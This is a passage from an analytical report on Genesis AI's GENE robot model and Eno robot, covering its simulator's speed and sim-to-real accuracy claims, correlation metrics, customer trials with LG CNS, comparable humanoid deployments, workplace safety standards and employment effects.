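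By the company's own figures, GENE-26.5 was below human level in May. It worked at about two-thirds of human speed and ruined nearly half the eggs. "Near-human" fairly describes its range of movements, which few other robots had matched, but overstates its reliability.

Genesis AI says its robot plays the piano "at a human level" but has not described a blind comparison with human pianists. The claim would be easy to test this way. Ballon (2026) reported in *A Robot Hand That Taught Itself to Play Piano* that researchers at the University of Southern California built a robotic hand that hears a melody and plays it back after two minutes of practice. Two musical judges listened to the hand and four human pianists without knowing which was which.

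## What the simulation tests show

Genesis AI wants to test each version of GENE on hundreds of tasks, with hundreds of attempts at each. Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026) estimates that one such evaluation would take an operator and a robot more than 200 hours. The company's simulator, Genesis World, takes less than half an hour. The 200-hour figure is probably too low, because the evaluation includes tens of thousands of attempts. A real robot can make about 200 attempts a day, so 20,000 would take 100 days.

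Engineers would need at least 2,000 hours, about a year of eight-hour working days, to compare ten versions of a model on hardware. In simulation they need about five hours, so they can check many more ideas before committing to an expensive training run.

In simulation, Genesis AI can also change one condition at a time. It varies about ten, including the lighting, the camera position, the shape of the objects and the wording of the instruction, and measures how much of its normal performance the model keeps. The company warns that a model that scores 80% under normal conditions may perform far worse when the lighting changes, which would matter in factories where daylight comes through the windows.

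Simulated tests can be repeated exactly. This reduces the role of chance in comparing two models, but any error in the simulator recurs in every run.

### What Genesis World has to get right

A model will behave in simulation as it does on a robot only if the camera images, the arm's response and the contact between objects are all realistic.

Nyx, the rendering software, produces images by tracing the paths of light through a scene, so shadows and reflections fall roughly where a real camera would record them. Engineers can photograph a real workspace with a phone and turn the pictures into a 3D scene for the simulated robot. Genesis AI says the gap between its images and real ones is 45% smaller than with the next-best simulator, which it doesn't name. It measured this with FID, a score that compares the statistics of two sets of images. FID is a reasonable check on appearance but doesn't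 measure friction or weight.

In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues built a simulator from video scans of real rooms and looked for the causes of its errors. Differences between the simulated and real images contributed more to the errors than differences in the physics, even though a person would hardly notice some of the visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects.

Genesis World's physics software has three methods for calculating contact, one of which prevents objects from overlapping at all. Many simulators let two objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, which models a plug in a tight socket poorly. The no-overlap method also calculates the forces in the arm's joints and at the point of contact together, so the simulated arm gives way when it meets resistance. The same software handles soft materials, which a simulated wire harness would need. Quadrants,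 the compiler, translates the code for different graphics chips and mainly affects speed.

The simulator also copies the robot's control software, including its delays. To find mismatches, engineers start a real and a simulated robot from the same position and run them side by side, choosing which one supplies the camera images. If the simulated arm drifts from the real one when both receive the same images, the cause must be the physics or the control software.

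Genesis AI keeps simulated data out of GENE's pre-training so that the simulation tests stay separate from the training. A model trained on a simulated socket with too little friction might learn to push too gently. It would then score better in that simulator and worse on a real socket, and the engineers would think they had improved it. The company plans to train models in simulation later, by trial and error. It will then need more tests on real robots, because tests in Genesis World will no longer be separate from the training.

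### The dispute over speed

The first version of the simulator, released in December 2024, attracted attention mainly for its speed. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* reported a peak of 43 million frames per second for simple scenes. Each frame is one physics step, here a hundredth of a second. The total counts the steps of many virtual robots running in parallel, so no single robot moved 430,000 times faster than in real life.

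A blog post then argued that the simulator was 150 times slower than its makers claimed. Genesis's developers replied with a long set of new speed tests and the scripts to repeat them. They confirmed that the original figure came from an arm in a "static setting", and added tests of arms that moved at random, collided with things or grasped objects. This was a fair response that also conceded part of the criticism, because a robot that touches nothing is much easier to simulate than one that grips a ball.

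Later measurements support neither side completely. *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot simulators, cites public benchmarks in which Genesis ran 2.7 to 11.8 times as fast as Nvidia's Isaac Gym. Genesis was clearly faster, but nearly all of that range is below the advertised 10 to 80 times.

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran seven simulators on the same consumer graphics card. It used Genesis 0.3.11, which predates Genesis World 1.0. The table shows five of the seven simulators.

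| Simulator | Arm moving at random (million steps per second) | Falling cubes (thousand steps per second) | Average mismatch with a real collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis 0.3.11 | 11.1 | 22 | 4.8 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3.5 | 166 | 4.2 cm |
| MJX | 1.9 | 5 | 4.0 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 1.9 | 472 | 5.4 cm |
| ManiSkill | 0.1 | 74 | 2.5 cm |

Genesis was three times as fast as its nearest rival when simulating a moving arm, but about 21 times slower than Isaac Lab when simulating a stack of falling cubes, which involves calculating many contacts. Depending on the scene, a single test could therefore rank it as the fastest simulator or one of the slower ones.

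For the last column, the researchers rolled a steel ball down a slope into 27 small wooden cubes and compared where the real and simulated cubes ended up. Genesis produced identical results in every run, with the cubes an average of 4.8 cm from their real positions, more than twice the width of a cube. The test used a single scene with approximate friction values, and most of the rivals did only slightly better.

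Genesis AI has since rebuilt much of the software. It says its new contact method runs up to 103 times faster than the traditional version in complex scenes, and that Quadrants makes its benchmarks run up to 4.6 times faster. But *Why A New Physics Simulator*, part of the documentation for the rebuilt version, still calls the simulator the "world's fastest physics engine" and repeats the old figure of 10 to 80 times. The cube test shows that this claim was too broad, at least for the older version.

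### The comparison with real robots

For judging GENE, the simulator's accuracy matters much more than its speed. In May 2026 Genesis AI published a direct test of that accuracy. The company ran three models of different sizes and designs, called Small, Medium and Large, on 14 tasks both in simulation and on hardware, with 200 episodes per task. If each model made 200 real attempts at each task, the test included 8,400 real attempts, far more than in most robotics studies.

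The Pearson correlation between the simulated and real results was 0.8996, with a 95% interval from 0.7439 to 0.9314. Suppose Rᵢ is the real success rate of model i, Sᵢ is its simulated success rate, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all the models. The correlation is then

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation.

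The second measure was the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which was 0.0166, with an interval from 0.0102 to 0.0474. It comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), whose researchers wanted a supplement to the Pearson correlation. When all the models are about equally good, a little luck in the real tests can change the correlation drastically. MMRV instead measures how much an engineer could lose by trusting the simulator's ranking:

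MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ(|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wᵢⱼ)

Here N is the number of models, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts models i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each model, the formula takes the largest real-world gap between it and any model the simulator misranks relative to it, then averages these gaps.

Here is an invented example with three models:

| Model | Real success | Simulated success | Largest gap in the wrong order |
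|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Large | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The simulator correctly ranks Small last but reverses the order of the other two. The MMRV is (0 + 0.03 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.02, and the Pearson correlation is 0.94. An engineer who relied on the simulation ranking would choose Medium, whose real success rate is three percentage points below the best.

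With three models, Genesis AI's 0.0166 could mean that the simulator swapped two models whose real success rates were 2.5 percentage points apart, which would be harmless. But the company doesn't say whether it averaged each model's results over all the tasks before calculating the measure, or calculated the measure for each task and then averaged. If it calculated the measure for each task, the same 0.0166 could come from a simulator that ranked the models perfectly on 13 tasks and swapped two models 35 points apart on another.

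### Why "89%" is not an accuracy rate

In its summary of the study, Genesis AI says that its simulation results correlate with real ones "at 89%". This correlation doesn't mean that the simulator gets 89 out of 100 attempts right.

Suppose three models succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on a real robot and 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in simulation. These points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is a perfect 1, but the simulator overstates every success rate, by 40 points for the worst model and 20 for the best. A company could rely on it to choose the best model, but not to tell a customer how often the robot will drop a part.

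A simulator can even rank models in the wrong order and still show a high correlation with real results. Suppose three models score 90%, 92% and 94% on an easy real task and 20%, 22% and 24% on a hard one. The simulator reverses the order both times, giving 94%, 92% and 90% on the easy task and 24%, 22% and 20% on the hard one. The correlation across the six points is 0.996, because the simulated scores, like the real ones, are much higher on the easy task. The MMRV is also low, at about 0.03, because choosing the wrong model lowers the real score by at most four points.

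The strength of this evidence therefore depends on which points Genesis AI used, which the company doesn't specify in its description. If it used three points, one for each model, the correlation is weak evidence, because three pairs of unrelated random numbers have a correlation of at least 0.9 about one time in seven. If it used 42 points, one for each model on each task, luck is not a plausible explanation, but differences in difficulty between the tasks could account for much of the result.

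### How much three models and 14 tasks can show

Genesis AI calculated its intervals with a method called the bootstrap. A computer randomly draws a new set of results from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. It does this a million times, and the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. Using this many rounds fixes the ends of the interval precisely, but it adds no information about tasks or models outside the study.

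Genesis AI probably calculated the interval by drawing individual attempts, as Jain and colleagues did in their own study. It could hardly have drawn whole models, because with only three models, two-thirds of the draws would contain only two different models and one in nine would contain the same model three times. If it drew attempts, the interval from 0.74 to 0.93 accounts for luck within the 14 tasks, but not for the chance that 14 other tasks, or a fourth model, would have produced a different result.

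The test was probably easier than everyday use because it compared models of different sizes, which often differ clearly in ability. Engineers will more often use the simulator to compare two versions of the same model whose success rates differ by a few points. The real tests can barely detect such a difference on any one task, because with 200 attempts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

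The company selected the 14 tasks and doesn't name them. It also doesn't say whether its engineers had tuned the simulator on the same tasks, which would make the agreement look better than it would be on new tasks. If the tasks were mostly picking up and placing solid objects, the study provides little evidence about wiring or assembly. Jain and colleagues warn that soft objects and complex contact remain difficult for current simulators. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) had a similar limit. Its simulated results for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with real ones, but the results for opening and closing things were less certain because there were fewer real attempts.

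Outsiders can't yet check the study. In a GitHub discussion, a user of the open-source simulator said they couldn't find the 14 tasks, the scripts behind the two measures, or the models of the robot hands. The person who replied confirmed this and offered to look into releasing the material on the measures, but said there was no plan to release the test system or the hand models.

Genesis AI also gave the three models open-loop scores, which engineers would otherwise use. The study's most convincing result is that these scores did not reflect the differences in how well the models worked on real robots.

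Two models can have the same average prediction error but perform differently. Suppose one model is wrong by 1 mm at each of ten moments while inserting a plug, and another is perfect at nine moments but wrong by 10 mm at the tenth, just as the plug reaches the socket. Both have an average error of 1 mm, but the second one misses. Jain and colleagues also found that prediction error was a poor guide to real performance. Genesis AI's closed-loop finding that more data improves zero-shot performance is therefore better evidence than its falling validation loss, though it is only as reliable as the simulator that produced it.

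### How other simulators compare

Several other groups have run the same kind of test, which makes Genesis AI's result easier to believe. Jain and colleagues tested five models in six real settings, with 20 attempts per model in each setting. They compared these 600 attempts with more than 93,000 simulated ones and found an average correlation of 0.83. They first had to train every model briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes to adapt it to the simulator's appearance. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the models accurately, and too much training lowered it again.

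Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, avoided the extra training, as Genesis AI did. Their system builds a simulated scene from a single video. Across seven tasks and five types of model, the average correlation was 0.911 and the MMRV 0.018, almost the same as Genesis AI's figures. When they tested PolaRiS, the simulator of Jain and colleagues, without the extra training, its correlation was more than 0.59 lower. The similar results make 0.90 plausible, but they also suggest that Genesis World is not far ahead of the field. (Nvidia, whose researchers helped to build SimFoundry, later invested in Genesis AI.)

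*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports absolute error, a measure that Genesis AI left out of its summary. The paper compares simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task. The scores, which give partial credit for unfinished tasks, differed by about four points on average and by 11 at most. The correlation was 0.969, but it compares tasks rather than competing models, so it could be high largely because the same tasks are hard in simulation and in reality.

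| Simulator | What the researchers compared | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis World | 3 models, 14 tasks | 0.90 | 0.017 |
| PolaRiS | 5 models, 6 settings, after extra training | 0.83 | Not given as an average |
| SimFoundry | 5 types of model, 7 tasks | 0.91 | 0.018 |
| REALM | 5 models, 9 tasks | 0.79 (0.88 after extra training) | 0.030 (0.015) |
| Genie Sim | 22 combinations of robot and task | 0.97 | Not given |

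The numbers don't make a league table, because each group used its own models, tasks and scoring.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), the source of the REALM figures, compared three simulators with 1,115 real attempts. It changed one factor at a time and found that a simulator could predict the effect of one change well and another badly. VLA-Arena, for example, had a correlation of 0.99 for reworded instructions but only 0.24 for changed lighting or blurred images. Unfamiliar objects caused the most failures on real robots, and only REALM, of the three simulators, reproduced this.

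This is a problem because Genesis AI uses its simulator to decide what data to collect next, based on which of its ten or so conditions cause failures. The company has published one overall correlation but none for the separate conditions. If Genesis World exaggerated the effect of lighting, the company could spend months recording in different light when its robot's real weakness was unfamiliar connectors.

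A newer kind of simulator uses a neural network trained on video instead of physics software. The network takes in the robot's movements and generates the images that should follow. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to avoid the engineering work that real-world testing requires. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, from the video company Runway, reports a correlation of 0.95 between real results and those in Runway's own simulator, across eight robot models. Human graders watched 1,450 simulated attempts and judged how far the robot got in each.

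Learned simulators have trouble with contact and long tasks. Jain and colleagues tested an open one, Ctrl-World, and found that it often generated false events when the robot touched an object. Its MMRV was 0.23, about 14 times Genesis AI's figure. *Uranus* (2026) tested two learned simulators, including its own, and the images from both got worse as the simulation went on. A simulator cannot be used to evaluate a four-minute cooking task if the egg's position gradually becomes unreliable. Genesis AI wants to combine the two approaches, using ordinary physics to track the objects and a learned model to add realism.

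### Whether the result carries over to Eno

Genesis AI published its study about three weeks before it unveiled Eno. In the study, the company doesn't mention the folding tower or say which hand the real robot used. The simulator includes the company's own hand and the commercial Wuji and Sharpa hands, but, as in the May videos, the real hand was probably not Genesis Hand 1.0.

Engineers will have to measure the friction, delays and flexibility of Eno's parts and put them into the simulator. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this helps but isn't decisive. Matching the simulator to the particular robot reduced the average error from 5.5 to 4.4 points across 14 combinations of robot and task. In the one task with a Wuji Hand, the error fell from 7.5 to 5 points.

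The rankings of models seem to hold up when the simulated physics is slightly wrong. When Jain and colleagues changed the friction and weight of objects by up to 20% and the controller settings by up to 10%, every model succeeded less often, but the correlation with real results stayed at 0.76 or above. Genesis World will therefore probably remain useful for choosing the better of two models for Eno, if they differ by more than a few points.

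Simulation is much less likely to predict how often Eno will fail in a factory. The smallest average error in these studies is four percentage points, while a difference as small as that between 99% and 99.9% success can decide whether a robot is worth installing. The company also lists the absence of wear and tear as an advantage of simulated tests. But factory operators need to know what happens after the soft skin has worn thin and the finger joints have loosened, and engineers can't simulate that until they have seen it happen to real hands.

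## What customer trials show so far

In November 2026, customers were testing a small number of Enos, according to Marchandon and Sterling. Genesis AI has published no results from these tests and has named only one partner for them, LG CNS, the IT services company of South Korea's LG group. The record of similar robots in other companies' factories and warehouses is therefore the best available guide to what Eno will have to achieve.

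### Where Eno is working and where it is meant to go

By June the company had built dozens of units, Vivian Sun told Marchandon and Lo Nostro. Most of them have probably stayed with its own engineers. The Robot Report printed a photograph the company released at the launch, which shows Eno moving boxes in a warehouse in Sunnyvale, California. It isn't clear from the caption whose warehouse it was or whether the robot was doing paid work.

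Genesis AI plans to start with factories, logistics companies and laboratories, then move to hotels and hospitals, and later to homes and outdoor work. This order makes sense because a warehouse has flat floors and trained staff, and the robot repeats the same job thousands of times a week, so engineers can find a fault, fix it and check the fix on the next shift. A hotel room is different after every guest, and in a home the robot may meet a toddler and have no technician nearby. eWeek expects uptime, reliability and total cost of ownership to matter most in the first markets.

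Genesis AI says Eno can go beyond moving boxes and manage whole workflows, such as keeping production lines stocked or preparing a building for the next shift. To keep a line stocked, Eno would have to notice that a bin is running low, find the right parts, drive them over and deal with anything blocking the aisle. The May demonstrations used arms without a mobile body and tested only object handling.

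### The agreement with LG CNS

The terms are in Genesis AI's *Partnering with LG CNS to Scale General-Purpose Robotics Across Enterprise Operations* (2026), published on the day Eno was unveiled. The two companies plan to test the robots at LG's operations in the United States and with LG CNS's American industrial customers, and later in other countries. The work has three stages:

1. **Evaluation:** They review manufacturing and logistics jobs at LG companies and other customers, and choose those where Eno could be most valuable.
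2. **Pilot:** They try the robot on site and write a "joint deployment playbook", which covers documenting the work, collecting data, training the model further and checking the results.
3. **Rollout:** They install robots across LG companies and LG CNS's customers.

The statement describes an agreement to look for suitable work. It names no site or specific task and includes no commitment to buy robots. It calls the partnership "long-term" but sets no length for any stage. Such an agreement is a normal first step, but it is little evidence of demand.

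The playbook also shows that GENE is still far from the "instant deployment" the company wants, because the pilot includes new data collection and further training. Genesis AI says each new task needs less data and time than the last. LG CNS could check this by recording how many hours of robot data the first, fifth and tenth tasks took. If the hours don't fall, every new customer will need its own team of engineers.

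Shin (2026) reports in *LG CNS to Develop Commercial Model for General-Purpose Robots with Genesis AI* that LG CNS will connect the robots to customers' existing processes. This helps Genesis AI, which has a small staff. A robot that moves boxes needs data on which order comes next and whether the conveyor has stopped, and that data is in warehouse software that Genesis AI has never seen.

But LG CNS has several other robots to choose from. It has invested in and partnered with Skild AI, according to The Korea Times' *LG CNS partners with Skild AI to develop humanoid solution* (2025). It also bought a stake in Dexmate, a Silicon Valley company whose robot, like Eno, has wheels and two arms, and has been training that robot for industrial sites, Digital Today reports. The LG group also makes its own robot, CLOiD. LG Electronics says CLOiD units practise moving, stacking and assembling parts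 in a copy of the company's washing machine plant in Tennessee. The Tennessee plant would be an obvious place to try Eno, but Eno would have to do better there than CLOiD.

The president of LG CNS said in Asia Business Daily's *We Will Be a Partner Throughout the Entire RX Process* that a system for training and checking robots at each site matters more to the business than the performance of individual robots. LG CNS is an integrator and has an interest in this view, which treats robots as interchangeable. If he is right, the company can replace Eno with a cheaper machine, and much of the profit will go to the integrator.

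### Whether the 2027 rollout is a delay

In June Genesis AI said it would begin production and "targeted customer deployments" by the end of 2026. Zhou also said that month that serious large-scale deployment was about a year and a half away, which means the end of 2027. In November he said he expected a wider rollout in 2027, which is not a delay because the company never promised one in 2026.

It is less clear whether Genesis AI will meet its 2026 target. A deployment normally means that a customer relies on the robot to get work done, but the November reports describe tests, in which the customer's staff can do the job themselves if the robot stops. "Targeted" is vague enough that the company could count a handful of test robots as meeting its goal, so the number of paying customers in 2027 will be a better measure of progress.

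### Why the United States comes first

Zhou plans to use American suppliers and contract manufacturers, which build other companies' designs. Early robots need frequent repairs, and engineers at the company's California headquarters can reach an American warehouse the same day. The plan also fits the LG agreement, which starts at LG's American operations.

Using a contract manufacturer saves Genesis AI the cost of building a factory, but the arrangement works best with a finished design and a large, steady order, and Eno has neither yet. If the trials show that a finger joint wears out too quickly, the company will have to change the design, and the manufacturer may have to replace tools and throw away parts.

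An entirely American supply chain would also be difficult. Small, strong electric motors generally use rare-earth magnets, and China makes the great majority of those magnets. Eno's hands alone have 40 motorised joints. Genesis AI has not named its manufacturers or said how much of the robot will come from the United States.

### What a trial has to measure

A useful trial compares the robot with the people who do the job now, over whole shifts. Five measures cover most of what a factory manager needs to know.

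| Measure | How to calculate it | How a company can flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | Finished tasks divided by scheduled hours | Count only the hours when the robot was running |
| Interventions per shift | Every time a person helps, on site or remotely | Leave out remote help |
| Uptime | Working time divided by scheduled time | Leave out charging and planned repairs |
| Damage | Cost of broken goods and equipment per 1,000 tasks | Count only damage that someone notices at once |
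| Cost per task | Robot, repairs, energy and human help, divided by finished tasks | Leave out engineers the supplier provides free |

If Eno tried to move one box a minute for an eight-hour shift and succeeded 99% of the time, it would fail on an average of 4.8 out of 480 boxes. If each failure took a person three minutes to fix, that person would spend about 14 minutes per shift fixing them.

The cost depends heavily on the success rate. The table below uses the robot cost calculated earlier from Eno's unverified price, which is $9 an hour or $72 a shift. It assumes that a worker paid for at $30 an hour finishes each task the robot fails.

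| Success rate | Failures per shift | Worker's time | Cost per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 14 minutes | 17 cents |
| 95% | 24 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 23 cents |
| 90% | 48 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 30 cents |
| 80% | 96 | 4 hours 48 minutes | 45 cents |

In the May videos, GENE worked at about two-thirds of human speed. If that also holds for boxes, a person would move 90 an hour, at 33 cents each. Eno would then be cheaper only if it succeeded at least 88% of the time, not counting electricity, installation and repairs.

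Repairs could matter more than failures. In the pessimistic case from the section on Eno's engineering, replacing its hands would cost $39,000 a year, which would add about 32 cents per box. Even at 99% success, the robot would then cost about 49 cents a box, well above the cost of the person. A one-week trial wouldn't show this expense because the hands would still be new.

Short trials also give poor estimates of the failure rate. Five failures in one shift of 480 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.4%. After 20 shifts with the same average, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. These ranges assume that failures are independent, but in practice they come in clusters, for instance when a supplier changes the tape on its boxes. A good trial has to run long enough to include some of these changes.

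### What similar robots have achieved

The most detailed public account of such a trial comes from Figure, which tested its two-legged Figure 02 robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them to within 5 mm on a welding fixture. Figure said in November 2025 that the robot had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars during an 11-month deployment.

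Figure gave a cycle time of 84 seconds for three parts, or about 129 parts an hour. The robot actually averaged 72 parts an hour (90,000 parts ÷ 1,250 hours), 56% of that rate. It may have been slower in the early months, or have spent part of its time waiting for the production line. The 1,250 hours equal about 125 ten-hour shifts, roughly half the weekdays in 11 months. Figure's targets were to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to need no human interventions in a shift, but it did not publish how many interventions there were.

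Customers' accounts matter too, because suppliers tend to describe trials favorably. In April 2025, Fortune reported that BMW described a much smaller operation than Figure's chief executive had suggested, with one robot working at a time. Figure disputed the article. According to later totals, the robot eventually did a substantial amount of real work, though on one narrow job.

Agility Robotics has gone further commercially with Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic storage boxes called totes. After a trial, the logistics company GXO began renting Digits in June 2024 for a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. By November 2025 the robots had moved more than 100,000 totes, an average of about 280 a day over roughly 17 months with 21 working days each. A person could move that many in a few hours, so the total is better evidence of sustained operation than of high productivity.

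Humanoid's HMND 01 is more like Eno because it has wheels and two arms. Humanoid and Siemens said in January 2026 that, in a trial at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, it moved 60 totes an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. At that pace, it would move 480 totes in an eight-hour shift, as in the example above, with up to 48 failures. The robot was therefore near the point where it might start to save money, but on a task much easier than wire harnessing.

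| Robot and customer | Published result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | Over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Figure retired the model, and no large order accompanied the results |
| Digit, GXO | Over 100,000 totes in about 17 months | A rental contract for an undisclosed number of robots |
| Digit, Toyota in Canada | A year-long pilot | A rental contract for seven robots in February 2026 |
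| HMND 01, Siemens | 60 totes an hour, over 90% success | Further joint work, with no order size given |
| A2-W, Fulin Precision | Work with boxes in a Chinese car-parts factory | An order for nearly 100 robots in August 2025 |

The largest order in the table went to AgiBot, a Chinese company whose A2-W, like Eno, has wheels and two arms. The order is encouraging for Eno's design, but the buyer, Fulin, had already set up a joint venture with AgiBot, so it had reasons to buy besides the robot's performance. Toyota wanted seven robots after a year of testing, which is better evidence of ordinary demand.

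None of the trials outside China had led to a publicly announced order of 100 or more robots by early 2026. Companies tend not to publicize failed trials, so the real record is probably worse than the table shows. UBTech, another Chinese maker, reported larger orders for its Walker robots, worth about 1.3 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) in 2025, but many of the buyers were centres that use robots to record training data rather than to make or move goods.

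If Eno's trials go like Toyota's, a customer that starts in late 2026 will decide in late 2027 and may order fewer than ten robots. To match Skild AI's revenue, Genesis AI would need to sell 1,100 Enos a year, which would take well over 100 such customers. LG could shorten this process by applying the results from one plant to many others, which is the strongest reason to take the agreement seriously even though it includes no firm commitments.

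A successful pilot evidently doesn't guarantee that the customer will stay with the same supplier. For its first trial of this kind in Germany, at its Leipzig plant, BMW chose AEON, a wheeled robot from the Swedish company Hexagon.

### The safety rules for working near people

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. The American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. A mobile base is covered by separate standards, including R15.08 in the United States and ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks.

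Two methods are especially relevant to Eno. In the first, sensors monitor the area and the robot slows or stops before anyone can touch it. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to react and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to start reacting when the person is at least 0.8 metres away, plus the distance the robot itself travels and a margin for sensor error.

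In the second method, the robot may touch a person, but only gently. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose content the 2025 standard absorbed. For the chest, it allows a steady force of 140 newtons and twice that, 280 newtons, in a brief impact. A simple model treats the body as a spring and estimates the force from the speed:

F = v × √(μ × k), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

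Here v is the collision speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_H is its mass, and m_R is the robot's effective mass, taken as the load plus half the arm's moving mass. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg.

Suppose Eno's arm has 8 kg of moving parts and carries a 3 kg box. Its effective mass is half the mass of the moving parts plus the box, or 7 kg, so μ is about 6 kg. The arm reaches the 280-newton limit at about 0.73 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the force would be about 386 newtons. The force limit can therefore restrict how many boxes Eno moves in an hour, even if GENE learns to work faster.

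The base is a bigger problem. If the whole robot weighs 120 kg, the weight listed in an unverified catalogue, the same formula limits its speed in a collision with a person to only about 0.32 metres per second, a quarter of walking speed. At normal speeds, the base has to detect people and stop before it reaches them. A sudden stop must not tip the raised tower, and the tower's joints need brakes to keep the panels from collapsing if the power fails.

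Soft, back-drivable hands help the robot stay within force limits, but they don't make every task safe. A hand that presses gently can still cause a serious injury if it is holding a kitchen knife, like the one used in the cooking demonstration. For this reason, the 2025 standard replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Engineers have to assess the robot together with its tool, load and surroundings.

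Having to reassess risks when a task changes is awkward for a general-purpose robot. GENE might learn to handle a new part in an hour, but if the part has sharp edges, the customer will still have to reassess the risks before people can work beside the robot. Genesis AI could reduce this work by having a whole family of tasks assessed in advance, with fixed limits on speed, force and tools.

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration relies on general rules, such as those for guarding machines and cutting off their power during repairs, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. The robot standards are voluntary, but an employer who ignored them would find it hard to defend itself after an accident.

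The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Before a machine goes on sale, its manufacturer has to assess the risks, document the design and attach the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU law. The regulation adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for protection against tampering with software that affects safety.

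Manufacturers can do this assessment themselves for many machines, but an independent body has to be involved if a safety function depends on machine learning that changes its own behaviour. Genesis AI can probably avoid this by keeping GENE out of the safety system. GENE would generate the movements, while a separate, conventional controller would limit the robot's speed and force and stop it when someone came too close. This is good engineering in any case, because nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will always detect a person.

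Starting in the United States lets the company change Eno's design during the trials without first completing the European process. Genesis AI still wants to sell in Europe, so it will have to complete that process later. In hospitals and homes, further standards will also apply, such as ISO 13482 for service robots, and Eno will be around people with no training in how to behave near it.

### Will Eno replace workers or help them?

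Eric Schmidt, an investor in Genesis AI, said in June 2026 that Eno would "amplify" human expertise rather than replace it, as Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported. A year earlier, the company's launch announcement gave its goal as "ultimately automating all physical labor". Genesis AI has since adopted gentler language about extending human capability, but the two aims conflict because if robots did all physical labour, there would be no human physical labour left to amplify.

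Both descriptions could be accurate in the short term. In the 480-box example, a person working alone needs 5 hours and 20 minutes. With an Eno that succeeds 99% of the time, the person spends about 14 minutes fixing failures. The robot amplifies that person's work, but the warehouse would have to move about 22 times as many boxes to need the same hours of human labour on this task.

Zhou argued in 2025 that 75% of companies worldwide struggle to fill jobs. He gave no source, and companies may struggle because the pay is low or the work is unpleasant. A robot that fills a vacancy doesn't immediately put anyone out of work, but it removes the pressure to offer better pay. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026, 53% of Americans were concerned that they or someone in their household would lose a job because of AI. The poll measured worry rather than actual job losses, and its question was about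 AI in general.

Economists have studied how earlier industrial robots affected employment and wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American regions whose industries were more or less exposed to robots between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found no overall job losses in Germany. New service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing, and many factory workers moved to new tasks with the same employer. Young people entering the labour market found fewer factory jobs.

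The difference between the two countries suggests that the result depends on more than the technology. Strong works councils and apprenticeships may have helped German companies retrain their staff, and Germany's exporters could sell more when their costs fell. *Will Robot Replace Workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) reviewed 644 estimates from 33 studies and found that the average effect on employment was close to zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

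Particular groups, such as the welders in one town, can still suffer serious losses when the average is near zero. These studies also mostly cover stationary robots that did a few repetitive jobs, which left people the varied work that required skilled hands. Eno is meant to do that varied work. If it succeeds, the studies will be a poor guide to its effects, because displaced workers will have fewer similar jobs to move into.

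There are still too few robots to measurably affect employment. Toyota, for example, has seven Digit robots at a plant with thousands of workers. Companies will probably leave vacancies unfilled before they dismiss anyone, so the first effects would appear in hiring. LG and other early customers could help show these effects by publishing the robot's success rate together with the hours people worked on the same tasks before and after the trial, and what those workers did next.
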